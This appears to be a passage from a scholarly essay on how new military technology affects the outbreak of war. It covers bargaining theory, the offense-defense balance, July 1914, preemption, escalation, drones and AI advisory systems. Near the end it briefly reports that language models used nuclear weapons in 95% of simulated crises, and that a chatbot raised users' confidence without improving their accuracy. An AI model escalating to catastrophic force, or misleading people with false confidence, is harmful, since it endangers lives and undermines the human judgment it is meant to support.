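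Another objection is that some stakes cannot be divided. If B holds such a stake, A gets nothing from peace and will fight whenever p is greater than cA. If cA is 0.1, a weapon that raises p from 0.05 to 0.3 would lead to war. Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another, and that domestic politics rules out compromise more often than the nature of the stake does. Powell argues that states could make a deal even over an indivisible stake by holding a lottery that A wins with probability p, which would spare both the costs of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result, so this too is a commitment problem.

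This is logically right, but Baliga and Sjöström note that pride or ideology can also rule out settling a dispute by coin toss. Beijing's long toleration of a separate government in Taiwan is a compromise of sorts, even though sovereignty over the island might seem indivisible in this way.

Leaders also make mistakes. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B thinks A's chance is 0.4, then with costs of 0.1 for each side, A wants at least 0.7 of the territory and B will give up no more than 0.5. They will fight even though some divisions would leave both better off. Fearon accepts that military analysts with the same information may disagree about what a technology will do in battle, because war is so complicated, and suggests that this may cause more disagreements about power than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, a leader whose rival stood firm in a crisis should sometimes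 conclude that the rival was stronger than expected, and Fearon did not know of a clear case of this. Mistakes therefore give weapons more influence on the decision than the model does, especially new ones not yet used in war.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon concedes something similar. Secrets and anarchy are always present, so they cannot explain why one dispute leads to war and another does not, which is also Levy's point about constant conditions. Fearon's examples of things that do vary are shifts in power and the costs of war relative to its benefits, and new weapons can change both.

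## Whether weapons that favor attackers cause wars

Some weapons may make war more likely by making it easier to attack, and scholars have studied this effect more than any other. The bargaining model gives a reason to expect it, because a weapon that makes attack more rewarding for both sides narrows the bargaining range. Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance. They disagree about what it includes, whether it can be measured, and how much it has contributed to the start of wars.

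### Defining the balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the argument its standard form in 1978. By his definition, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to protect one's own. This involves two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that can attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better by attacking or by waiting, which mainly affects crises.

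Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann express cost as a ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender spends. If the ratio is 3, a state that spends $10 billion on its army is safe from a rival that spends $20 billion. They assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can, and they include the effects of geography and army size along with technology.

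In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) defines the ease of conquest as the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources. This definition includes diplomacy, so an alliance that would bring help to a victim favors the defense just as a fortress does. Conquest is almost never easier than defense, so Van Evera uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual.

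*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) defines a change as favoring the offense if it raises A − D, where A is the value to a state of attacking its neighbor and D is the value of defending against the neighbor's attack. Changes other than new weapons can also do this. In the seventeenth century, a king had to pay for his army's food at home, but abroad the army could live largely by plunder. Before attacking Spain in 1667, Louis XIV remarked that it would be more convenient to send the army into Spanish territory than to feed it at his subjects' expense.

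What people conclude about a weapon can depend on the definition they choose. Many writers say that tanks favored attackers in the 1930s, because Germany used them to overrun France, while strategists in the 1970s and 1980s thought the defense had the advantage on the border between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had thousands of tanks. Fearon's explanation is that Germany worked out how to use tanks before its enemies did, which raised its chance of winning. This was a change in the balance of power, and such a change moves the bargaining range without narrowing it. A weapon that helps whichever side masters it first may still be dangerous for reasons other than favoring attack.

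### Why easy conquest might lead to war

Jervis was mainly interested in states that are content with what they have. Even these states face a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer can make others less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when the offense has the advantage, and worse still when states cannot tell whether another state is preparing to defend itself or to attack. These two conditions, each present or absent, combine to give four "worlds".

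| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers and defenders need the same forces** | The most dangerous world. Attacking is the best way to stay safe, and peaceful states look like aggressors. | The dilemma exists but is mild, because arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from others'. |
| **Attackers and defenders need different forces** | Aggression may be easy, but an aggressor's preparations give warning. | The safest world. Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

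Jervis thought that most of history resembled the world at the top right, and that Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous world. He thought it could have been the safest if its leaders had understood the technology they had. He also admitted that the theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war.

Van Evera lists ten ways easy conquest leads to war. Greedy states see more to gain. States that only want safety try to seize buffer zones and raw materials, and they resist their rivals' gains more fiercely, since a small conquest can lead to a large one. Attacking first brings a bigger reward, and so does attacking before a rival grows stronger. Suppose a state has twice its neighbor's forces but will soon have only half as many as its neighbor. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither state can conquer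 the other before or after the change. If an attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the first state can conquer its neighbor now, but the neighbor will soon be able to conquer it.

Diplomacy gets harder as well. States keep more secrets, trust agreements less and build arms faster. They are also more inclined to act without warning and present others with a fait accompli, which leaves both sides little room to back down. And because states buy offensive forces when offense works, conquest becomes easier still. Van Evera finds that easy conquest helps peace in one way, by making threatened states more willing to come to each other's aid, but he thinks the other effects outweigh it.

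Fearon finds many of these arguments plausible but incomplete. They show why states might behave more dangerously, but few show why the two sides cannot settle without fighting. Leaders who see that attack has become easier can also try to reduce the danger. After Napoleon, European governments knew what a mass army could do. They might have agreed, openly or tacitly, to act against any state that built one, in which case a technology that favored attack would have led to peace.

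### Real and perceived advantages

One version of Van Evera's theory concerns how easy conquest is, and another concerns how easy leaders think it is. To test both, he estimated the balance between offense and defense in Europe for each period since the eighteenth century.

| Period | Military conditions favored | Military and diplomatic conditions together favored | Leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
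|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
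| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

In Van Evera's estimates, the amount of war follows leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance closely and the real balance more loosely. But he made these estimates already knowing when the wars had happened. He counts 1890 to 1918 as a period of high warfare, although no two great powers fought each other in Europe for the first 24 of those years.

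Van Evera also counts diplomacy as part of the balance between attack and defense, and much of his case depends on it. By his own estimate, military conditions favored neither attackers nor defenders between 1856 and 1871. Prussia could attack Austria in 1866 because Britain, France and Russia stayed neutral, which is evidence about the effects of neutrality but only weak evidence about weapons. Fearon objects that including diplomacy in the balance brings the theory close to a tautology, because war can be expected to be rarer when states act to prevent it.

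Van Evera found the same pattern in ancient China, where large infantry armies replaced chariots and war became more frequent and brutal. The number of independent Chinese states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth century and one in the late third. He uses this decline to measure how easy conquest had become. But states mostly disappear through war, so more war would make conquest look easier by this measure, almost regardless of what caused the war.

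### July 1914

In Van Evera's table, leaders' beliefs differ from the overall reality only in 1890–1918, so the claim that beliefs matter more than reality depends heavily on why war broke out in 1914.

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that Europe's armies had persuaded themselves and the public that attackers would win quickly. A British general, R.C.B. Haking, wrote that the offensive would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". But machine guns, fast-firing rifles, barbed wire and railroads had made defenders much stronger, as several recent wars had shown. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000, he reasoned, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders when everyone fires once a minute, and 10,000 more when everyone fires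 ten times. He left out that the attackers have to cross open ground while the defenders shoot from trenches.

Jack Snyder, another political scientist, traced much of this faith to the armies' own interests. French officers, for example, feared that politicians would replace the professional army with a militia of reservists. Reservists might be good enough to hold a trench, but officers could argue that only long-serving soldiers could carry out a bold attack.

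The crisis began on June 28, 1914, when a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary decided to use the murder as a reason to crush Serbia, and in early July Germany promised its support, although Russia might come to Serbia's defense. On July 23 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. Serbia accepted most of the demands, but Austria-Hungary declared war on July 28 and soon began shelling Belgrade.

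Russia now had to decide whether to mobilize. Its army was huge but slow to assemble, and its generals warned that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt a later mobilization against Germany. On July 30 the tsar agreed to mobilize against both.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, General Alfred von Schlieffen had proposed in 1905 to march through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army in about forty days, and then move the troops east against Russia. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, left the Netherlands out, which squeezed the armies into a narrow strip of Belgium and required them to seize the fortress of Liège almost immediately. In 1913 Moltke also canceled the alternative plan to deploy a large force in the east, so Germany had no way to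 fight Russia without first attacking France.

Russian mobilization therefore threatened the whole German plan. On July 31 Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilizing, and the next day it declared war on Russia. A report that Britain might keep France out of the war misled the kaiser into asking Moltke to send the army east, but Moltke said this was impossible. Germany declared war on France on August 3 and invaded Belgium on August 4, and Britain entered the war that night.

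Van Evera can attribute nearly every step toward war in 1914 to the belief that attackers had the advantage. Austria-Hungary and Germany tried to present Europe with a fait accompli. Russia and France hurried to mobilize because they thought a few days could decide the war, and Germany hurried to attack for a similar reason. If their leaders had known how strong defenders were, they could have waited. On this reading, technology gave every country a reason to keep the peace, but the leaders misunderstood it.

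Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects almost all of this. Drawing on newer historical research, Lieber argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knowing it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In this account, they did not misjudge modern warfare, lose control of events, or attack because they feared their enemies would move first. If Lieber is right, German leaders understood a technology that should have discouraged them and went to war anyway because they cared so much about power.

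The evidence in 1914-1918-online's article supports part of each account. Moltke came to expect a long war. He kept the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could import goods through it during a blockade. He also tried to build up supplies, but the war ministry stopped him because it expected whoever lost the first battles to give up. Germany's military leaders disagreed about how long the war would last, but they all agreed that Germany needed a powerful offensive, partly because they expected the war to be terrible and saw an overwhelming attack as the only chance of making it short.

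Lieber also denies that Germany went to war with the kind of plan for quick victory that scholars associate with Schlieffen. The historian Terence Zuber had gone further and argued that there never was a Schlieffen plan, but many other historians disagreed.

Moltke's expectations suggest that German leaders were not simply ignorant of what modern weapons could do, and that this knowledge did not stop them from going to war. But weapons may still have mattered. German planners calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for them to beat, and in December 1912 Moltke said of a possible war, "the sooner, the better". He would have had less reason to hurry if he had believed that a smaller German army could hold off a larger Russian one from behind trenches and barbed wire.

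In more than a century of argument over the origins of the First World War, every consensus has proved "fragile and short-lived", according to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*. Fearon notes that the war inspired much of offense-defense theory, so it is not surprising that the theory fits that war, and any serious test needs other cases.

### Railroads, guns, tanks and nuclear weapons

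*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examined four major changes in military technology since 1850 to test the theory that weapons that favor attackers make war more likely. A later book developed this test. According to *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber took the theory's core to be that greater mobility helps attackers and greater firepower helps defenders. Railroads and tanks should then have made war more likely, while better rifles and artillery, and later nuclear weapons, should have made it less likely.

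Lieber criticizes Van Evera's theory more severely than any other, but both agree that a technology with an obvious use in attack may help defenders more. Railroads let attackers assemble and move large armies quickly, and Prussia's fast victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 seemed to show that this favored attackers. But defenders can use trains too, and Lieber finds that states can use new mobility for defense as well as attack. Van Evera notes that invaders often could not use the enemy's lines, because countries used different track widths and retreating troops destroyed the rails, while defenders could still use trains behind their own front.

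Rifles and artillery became far deadlier in the decades before 1914, which should have discouraged attacks. Lieber argues, however, that soldiers can learn to overcome firepower, for instance by making better use of cover. War still broke out, whether or not leaders understood the new weapons.

Tanks should have made war more likely once leaders saw how much these weapons helped attackers. In the late 1930s most leaders outside Germany did not see this, and even many Germans had doubts. Hitler was convinced, but Van Evera traces his faith in attack to ideas about racial struggle that Hitler had absorbed in his youth, long before Germany had an armored force. Van Evera also thinks French, British and Soviet leaders did less to oppose Hitler because they overestimated the strength of the defense and so found German expansion less frightening. Belief in a strong defense can therefore contribute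 to war, at least when one state is bent on conquest.

Lieber finds that the superpowers kept competing even though nuclear weapons should have calmed their rivalry, and that they used threats to get around the danger. Van Evera grants that they competed much harder than they needed to, but argues that this was because their leaders were slow to understand how safe the weapons had made them.

Lieber concludes that technology "can occasionally favor offense or defense" but that beliefs about it have "little effect on the likelihood of war". *Strategic Studies Quarterly* objects that Lieber does not test the argument Van Evera made, because he looks only at equipment, while Van Evera also considers how armies plan to use it. Lieber's own explanation, the balance of power, is also hard to measure, since power depends on skill, geography and national unity as well as troop numbers.

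Lieber's cases are good evidence against the idea that a new weapon decides whether there is war, but they cannot rule out a moderate effect. If a weapon raised the yearly risk of war from 2% to 3%, a historian looking at four technologies would have almost no chance of noticing. But the theory's defenders can explain a war by the real balance between offense and defense, by beliefs about that balance or by diplomacy, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

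### War since 1648

Fearon compared two longer periods of European history and found the opposite of what the theory predicts. He inferred whether attackers or defenders had the advantage from how the wars were fought, which avoided judging weapons one at a time. Long wars with many sieges and few decisive battles suggest that defenders had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that attackers did. Jervis also expected wars to be short, as well as frequent, when attackers have the advantage.

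The figures come from Levy's data on great-power wars.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wars | 20 | 4 |
| Wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average length | 6.65 years | 0.83 years |
| Median length | 6 years | 0.4 years |
| Average battle deaths | 228,000 | 112,750 |

By this measure defenders were stronger before the French Revolution than after it, yet great powers fought each other more than three times as often. Military historians mostly agree that defenders had the advantage in that period. Engineers had learned to build fortresses that could resist artillery, and an army that marched past one left its supply line exposed. Troops deserted so readily that commanders could not let them look for food unguarded. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could expect from a string of victories was some small frontier town, or land that would not repay the cost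 of the campaign. Napoleon's mass armies ended this kind of war, but the four decades after his defeat were among the most peaceful Europe had known.

Fearon argues that a strong offense makes war a bigger gamble. When armies could take only a few fortresses, a king could lose a war and keep the throne. After Napoleon, an army that won one or two battles might enter the enemy's capital.

To see how this affects bargaining, suppose two states share a region, and each cares more about keeping its last piece of territory than about gaining more. Fearon represents this by valuing a share x of the region at √x. If war gives everything to one side or the other with equal chances, its expected value is 0.5, which is what a state gets from a certain share of 0.25. Each state therefore prefers peace as long as it has more than a quarter of the region. Now add a stalemate in which each keeps half,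 and make all three outcomes equally likely. War is then worth

(√0 + √0.5 + √1) / 3 ≈ 0.57,

the same as a certain share of about 0.32. The range of peaceful settlements shrinks from 0.25–0.75 to 0.32–0.68, because war has become less frightening. In this example the range exists even though fighting costs nothing, simply because the states dislike risk.

The record of governments that fought wars fits this account. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne to an enemy or to a revolt after a war. One study that Fearon cites found that 18.8% of governments that fought wars between 1815 and 1975 fell violently during the war or within three years of its end, about twice the rate for states at peace. Among governments that started a war and lost it, 44% fell this way. Leaders also seem to have become more selective about which wars they start. Great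 powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800, but 73.6% in the nineteenth century and 66.7% in the twentieth.

Politics had changed as well as technology. After the French Revolution, rulers had to justify a lost war to their people, and Fearon thinks this combined with the new armies to make rulers cautious. The diplomatic settlement of 1815 also resolved many old quarrels. The later period had only four wars, too few to tell how much each change contributed.

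The method also has a weakness, because it looks only at wars that happened. If nineteenth-century leaders attacked only when they expected to win quickly, their wars would have been short and decisive even if defenders usually had the advantage. Such caution would also explain why attackers succeeded more often after 1800. Diplomacy shortened some wars too. Van Evera notes that Bismarck ended the war of 1866 quickly partly because he feared that France or Russia would intervene.

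Van Evera accepts Fearon's logic but replies that very few leaders in history argued for caution because the offense was strong. Moltke, at least, deeply feared a coming war and yet wanted it sooner. Fearon's best answer is that no two great powers fought each other in Europe between 1890 and the outbreak of war in 1914, when leaders' faith in attack was at its height. The risk of losing everything could have influenced those leaders even if none of them stated the argument.

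Some of Fearon's evidence supports the usual theory. Of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by sea, and distance makes attack harder. Neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so distance can explain only part of this. The other main evidence for the theory is the long peace among great powers since 1945, though it may partly continue the centuries-long decline in great-power war.

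The effect of making attack easier may also depend on how large the attacker's advantage already is. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) finds in a formal model that states become worse off as attack gets easier, but better off again once the attacker's advantage is very large. How well off states are depends on their arms spending and war losses as well as on how often they fight, so this result does not directly show how the likelihood of war changes. Still, if the effects of easier attack can reverse, scholars who look for a straight-line relationship between easy attack and war may be looking for the wrong pattern.

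### Measuring the balance

Fearon turned to the record of wars because judging the balance between attack and defense from the weapons themselves seemed hopeless. Railroads and rifles improved in the same decades, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Even a single weapon is hard to classify, because it may help attackers in one pair of states and defenders in another, and its effect depends on how armies use it. Levy reached the same conclusion in a 1984 review, and warned that anyone who infers the balance from how wars turned out cannot then use it to predict which side will win. Levy thought they could legitimately use it to predict how often wars happen, as Fearon does.

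Glaser and Kaufmann are more hopeful, arguing that scholars do not need to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones because military planners already estimate what forces a particular state would need to defeat another. Sean Lynn-Jones also defends a measure based on the resources each side needs. Such estimates could help judge, for example, how large a force China would need to take Taiwan. But, as Fearon points out, if the offense-defense balance is different for every pair of states, it cannot explain why one century was more peaceful than another.

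Stephen Biddle, who studies how armies fight, thinks that tactics often matter more than equipment. In March 1918 German troops broke through the British lines in France with much the same kinds of weapons that had produced a stalemate for three years. They moved in small groups, used cover, and went around strong points. If tactics can change the result this much, it is hard to tell from an army's weapons alone whether it could win by attacking.

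Whether attackers have the advantage can also depend on the size of the forces. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled what happens when both sides invest more in the same kind of fighting. In a ground invasion, larger armies help the attacker at first, because the defender cannot cover the whole border and the attacker can push through the gaps. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the border, further growth in both armies helps the defender. The history of European armies fits this fairly well. Van Evera notes that the mass armies of the 1790s could sweep past border forts, while the much larger armies of the First World War filled the western front from end to end and left no way around.

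Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in attacks on computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has ten flaws, that attacker and defender search for them separately, and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has a chance q of finding any given flaw, the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))¹⁰.

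When q is 1%, the attacker's chance of finding an unfixed flaw is about 9%, because the attacker rarely finds anything. The chance rises to 94% when q is 50%, then falls back to about 9% when q is 99%, because the defender has fixed nearly everything. As q rises, the same tools help attackers first and defenders later, but this depends on defenders fixing flaws as fast as they find them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect some uses of AI mainly to let both sides do more of what they already do. A technology like this could therefore favor attackers for some years and defenders later. A single classification made when it was new would then be wrong for one of those periods.

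## How new weapons change the danger in a crisis

The balance between attack and defense usually changes over years, but a crisis can turn into war within days. During a crisis, how leaders expect the fighting to go can give them a reason to attack or to wait. If both sides expect a long war of attrition, they risk little by waiting two more days for an answer to a diplomatic note, but the same delay could lose either of them the war if they expect the first hour of fighting to decide which side keeps its air force.

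### Attacking and attacking first

An offensive advantage makes attacking easier than defending, regardless of who moves first, while a first-strike advantage favors the side that moves first. A weapon can create either one without the other. Two fleets within range of each other's missiles may each be able to sink most of the other by firing first, even though neither country could land an army on the other's coast. Two armies may both find it easier to take ground than to hold it, but if each can soon retake what it lost, neither loses much by letting the other attack first. The fleets are more dangerous in a crisis because each has a reason to fire before the other does.

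A preemptive attacker thinks the other side is about to attack and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker fears what the other side could do in a few years. Proof that the other side had no plans to attack would remove the motive for a preemptive war but not for a preventive one.

Governments often blur the distinction between preemptive and preventive war. Lindley (2006) notes in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* that American doctrine embraced both after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Bush administration spoke of preemption before it invaded Iraq in 2003, but Iraq was not about to attack the United States, so by the usual definition the war was preventive.

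### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides that both want peace could frighten each other into war. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may fear that the householder will shoot, and the householder may fear that the burglar, expecting this, will shoot first. Each then has a reason to fire in self-defense.

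A simple calculation shows where weapons come in. Let F be what a state loses in a war that it starts, and S what it loses in a war that the other side starts. Let q be its estimate of the chance that the other side is about to attack, and suppose that it loses nothing if no war comes. Waiting then costs qS on average, and attacking costs F for certain. The state does better to attack if

q > F / S.

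With invented numbers, if F is 60 and S is 100, a state will attack only when it thinks an attack on it is more than 60% likely. Now suppose that both sides buy missiles that can destroy most of the other's forces on the ground, so that F falls to 20. The threshold falls to 20%, and a crisis could go like this:

1. A faulty radar leads A to put the chance of an attack at 10%. This is too low for A to strike, but it puts its bombers on alert.
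2. B sees the bombers and cannot tell a precaution from a preparation. It raises its own estimate to 15% and readies its missiles.
3. A sees the missiles. It also realizes that B may now be afraid of A, and could attack for that reason. A's estimate rises to 25%.
4. A attacks.

With the older weapons, the same alarms would have left two nervous countries on alert.

This spiral, like the one Baliga and Sjöström describe, needs something to start it, such as a small chance of an attack by mistake. Fearon also argues that mutual suspicion alone is not a coherent explanation of war. A could have telephoned B after the first step, although a call helps only if the other side believes it. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for roughly this purpose.

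Schelling concluded that protecting missiles can matter more for peace than protecting cities, an idea many people find odd. If the other side has a secure second strike, an attacker will suffer almost as much in a war it starts as in one it does not. F is then close to S, and the threshold is close to 100%. Protected missiles would make a war far more destructive, but they give both sides time in a crisis.

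### How often states have preempted

Dan Reiter, a political scientist, compared this idea with the historical record in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He examined the wars between states since 1816 and counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's war with its neighbors in 1967. The standard list at the time had 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, so fewer than one in twenty was preemptive. Reiter also found other motives in all three.

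The 1967 war is the clearest example. In mid-May, after a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, on Israel's border. It then told United Nations peacekeepers to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On May 30 Jordan signed a defense pact with Egypt. Israel had called up its reserves, which took so many people from their jobs that the country could not stay mobilized for long.

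Egypt parked its warplanes in the open, and Israel had only a few airfields, so whoever struck first could expect a great advantage. On the morning of June 5, 1967, Israeli aircraft bombed Egypt's airfields. They destroyed most of its air force on the ground within hours, and Israel won the war in six days.

Israel had some reason to fear an Egyptian attack, since Egypt's military chief had prepared one for late May before President Nasser called it off. But by June American intelligence did not expect Egypt to attack soon, and thought Israel would win no matter who struck first. Menachem Begin, who had been in the Israeli cabinet, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. Israel also wanted to reopen the straits and could not keep waiting. The exposed airfields explain much better why the war began with an air raid on a Monday morning than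 why Israel and Egypt were enemies.

Reiter thinks that politics usually restrains leaders who are tempted to preempt, because a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose foreign support. In October 1973, Israel had to decide whether to strike first when it learned a few hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were going to attack. The army's chief of staff asked to bomb Syria before the attack began. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared losing American support.

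So leaders seldom go to war out of Schelling's kind of fear alone. But Reiter's count would miss some of the harm that first-strike advantages do. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out that even small first-strike advantages can contribute to other types of war, because they narrow the bargaining range. A historian would attribute those wars to another cause.

States also try to remove the temptation to strike first. After the 1967 war, Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft. If governments usually protect their forces, or back away from crises they know to be dangerous, preemptive wars will be rare even if exposed forces are very dangerous. The rarity of such wars therefore doesn't show that exposed forces are safe.

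Preemptive wars are also a larger share of great-power wars than of all wars. Two of the three preemptive wars Reiter identifies were great-power wars, if China already counted as a great power in 1950, and there were only a handful of great-power wars in the whole century. But if Lieber is right about Germany's motives in 1914, only one of those two was preemptive.

### Escalation by choice and by accident

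New weapons could also turn a clash that both sides meant to keep small into a major war. Caitlin Talmadge, who studies nuclear strategy, tested this idea against three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). The cases largely cast doubt on new technology as an independent, primary cause of escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided. More often, leaders who already had reasons to escalate used the technology to do so. Talmadge's *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk* reports a preliminary finding that where new weapons and escalation did go together, policymakers had usually arranged it deliberately.

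A government may want a weapon that makes escalation more likely, because it can make the government's threats easier to believe and so make war less likely. In the 1950s NATO began placing short-range nuclear weapons in West Germany, some of them so close to the border that a Soviet invasion could have overrun them quickly. Commanders might have had to use them or lose them. That made a war in Europe more likely to turn nuclear, which also gave Moscow a reason not to start one.

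Three cases are too few to show how often technology drives escalation. Even if leaders escalate only when they are already willing to, they may still need the right weapon to do it.

The main counterargument is that states have tangled their nuclear and conventional forces together, as James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack can also detect conventional missiles. In a war over Taiwan, China might attack the satellites only to help its conventional missiles get through, but Washington might think that a nuclear strike was coming. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If American aircraft attacked the conventional ones and accidentally hit nuclear ones too, Beijing might think that the United States was trying to destroy its nuclear forces.

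This danger predates dual-purpose satellites. Barry Posen, another political scientist, warned in the 1980s that American submarines hunting Soviet attack submarines would probably sink some that carried nuclear missiles. But in 1986 the U.S. Navy openly described those missile submarines as targets, which fits Talmadge's finding that leaders build in these risks on purpose. China likewise chose to buy a missile with two kinds of warhead. Still, leaders who choose such a system in peacetime may badly misjudge how a frightened opponent will react to it, or how they themselves will react if someone attacks it.

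The Cold War may also be a poor guide to some newer weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that such weapons may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons. Harold Trinkunas of Stanford, who helped assemble the set of articles that the paper introduces, said on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that Cold War assumptions about deterrence came from a relationship between two countries, while more states now have nuclear weapons. If a cyberattack could disable missiles that only a nuclear strike could once have destroyed, a leader might try it much earlier in a crisis because it would kill nobody directly. The target state would still have as much reason to panic.

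### Weapons without crews

Leaders are likely to be more willing to use force when it puts none of their own soldiers at risk. According to research cited in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), American presidents, security officials and the public are all more willing to send drones than aircraft with crews. Drones can also cost less. Lin-Greenberg compares a crewed reconnaissance plane at $17 million with a similar drone at just over $4 million.

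But leaders also have less reason to retaliate when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg suggests that leaders who lose a drone see less need to weaken the enemy or protect their own reputation for resolve, and that they are less angry and so less willing to take risks for revenge. They can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a captured pilot.

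The two incidents differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew, since the jet was Russia's second loss to Turkey in two months. To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals had to agree on how to respond to a crisis after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. Lin-Greenberg randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew, kept everything else the same, and repeated the game several times with different players. The wargames and a follow-up survey experiment on military officers both supported the theory that leaders retaliate with more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

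The random assignment makes this better evidence than any pair of real incidents. But players in a wargame do not face voters or grieving families, and a real leader's anger may be harder to predict. In 2019 Iran shot down a U.S. Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. Even so, by his own account, he called off American strikes on Iran only ten minutes before they were due to begin, after a general told him that about 150 people would die.

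Whether drones make war more likely overall depends on how many incidents they cause as well as on how dangerous each incident is. The wargames measured only what happens after a loss. Suppose a country flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival's coast, the rival shoots down one in ten, and 4% of those losses lead to serious fighting. The yearly risk of serious fighting is about 4%. With drones, the country might fly 50 missions, and the rival might shoot down one in five because it too expects less trouble. Even if only 1% of those losses led to serious fighting, the yearly risk would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, but Lin-Greenberg notes that states increasingly attack their rivals' drones.

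Drones can also reduce the fear of a surprise attack. Lin-Greenberg describes other researchers who expect drones to spot an enemy's preparations early enough for the defender to respond and deter the attack.

### AI in warning and advice

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, describe two ways existing AI could affect a decision to go to war. A system could act by itself, for example if two navies' underwater drones reacted to each other in ways neither navy intended, or if a program automatically responded to a cyberattack. It could also advise the people who decide. They think the second use is coming soon, and intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and analyze the information leaders rely on.

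Governments are unlikely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but argues that political leaders would neither give up the decision nor follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The argument is convincing about the launch decision itself, but a leader's judgment also depends on earlier reports and warnings that AI may have helped produce.

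AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response, but new missiles that use AI to steer around radars and defenses could cut this to less than ten. This probably overstates the change for countries with good satellites, which can detect the heat of a missile's launch however it steers afterward. Still, any loss of time matters. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in secret for almost a week before he announced a blockade, and many of the most dangerous ideas came up in the early days. On the other hand, AI could speed up the analysis of a warning and so leave leaders more of the available time to think, if they trusted the analysis.

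People might trust AI too much. Erskine and Miller worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports research at Wharton in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot raised its users' confidence while "bringing them no closer to the truth".

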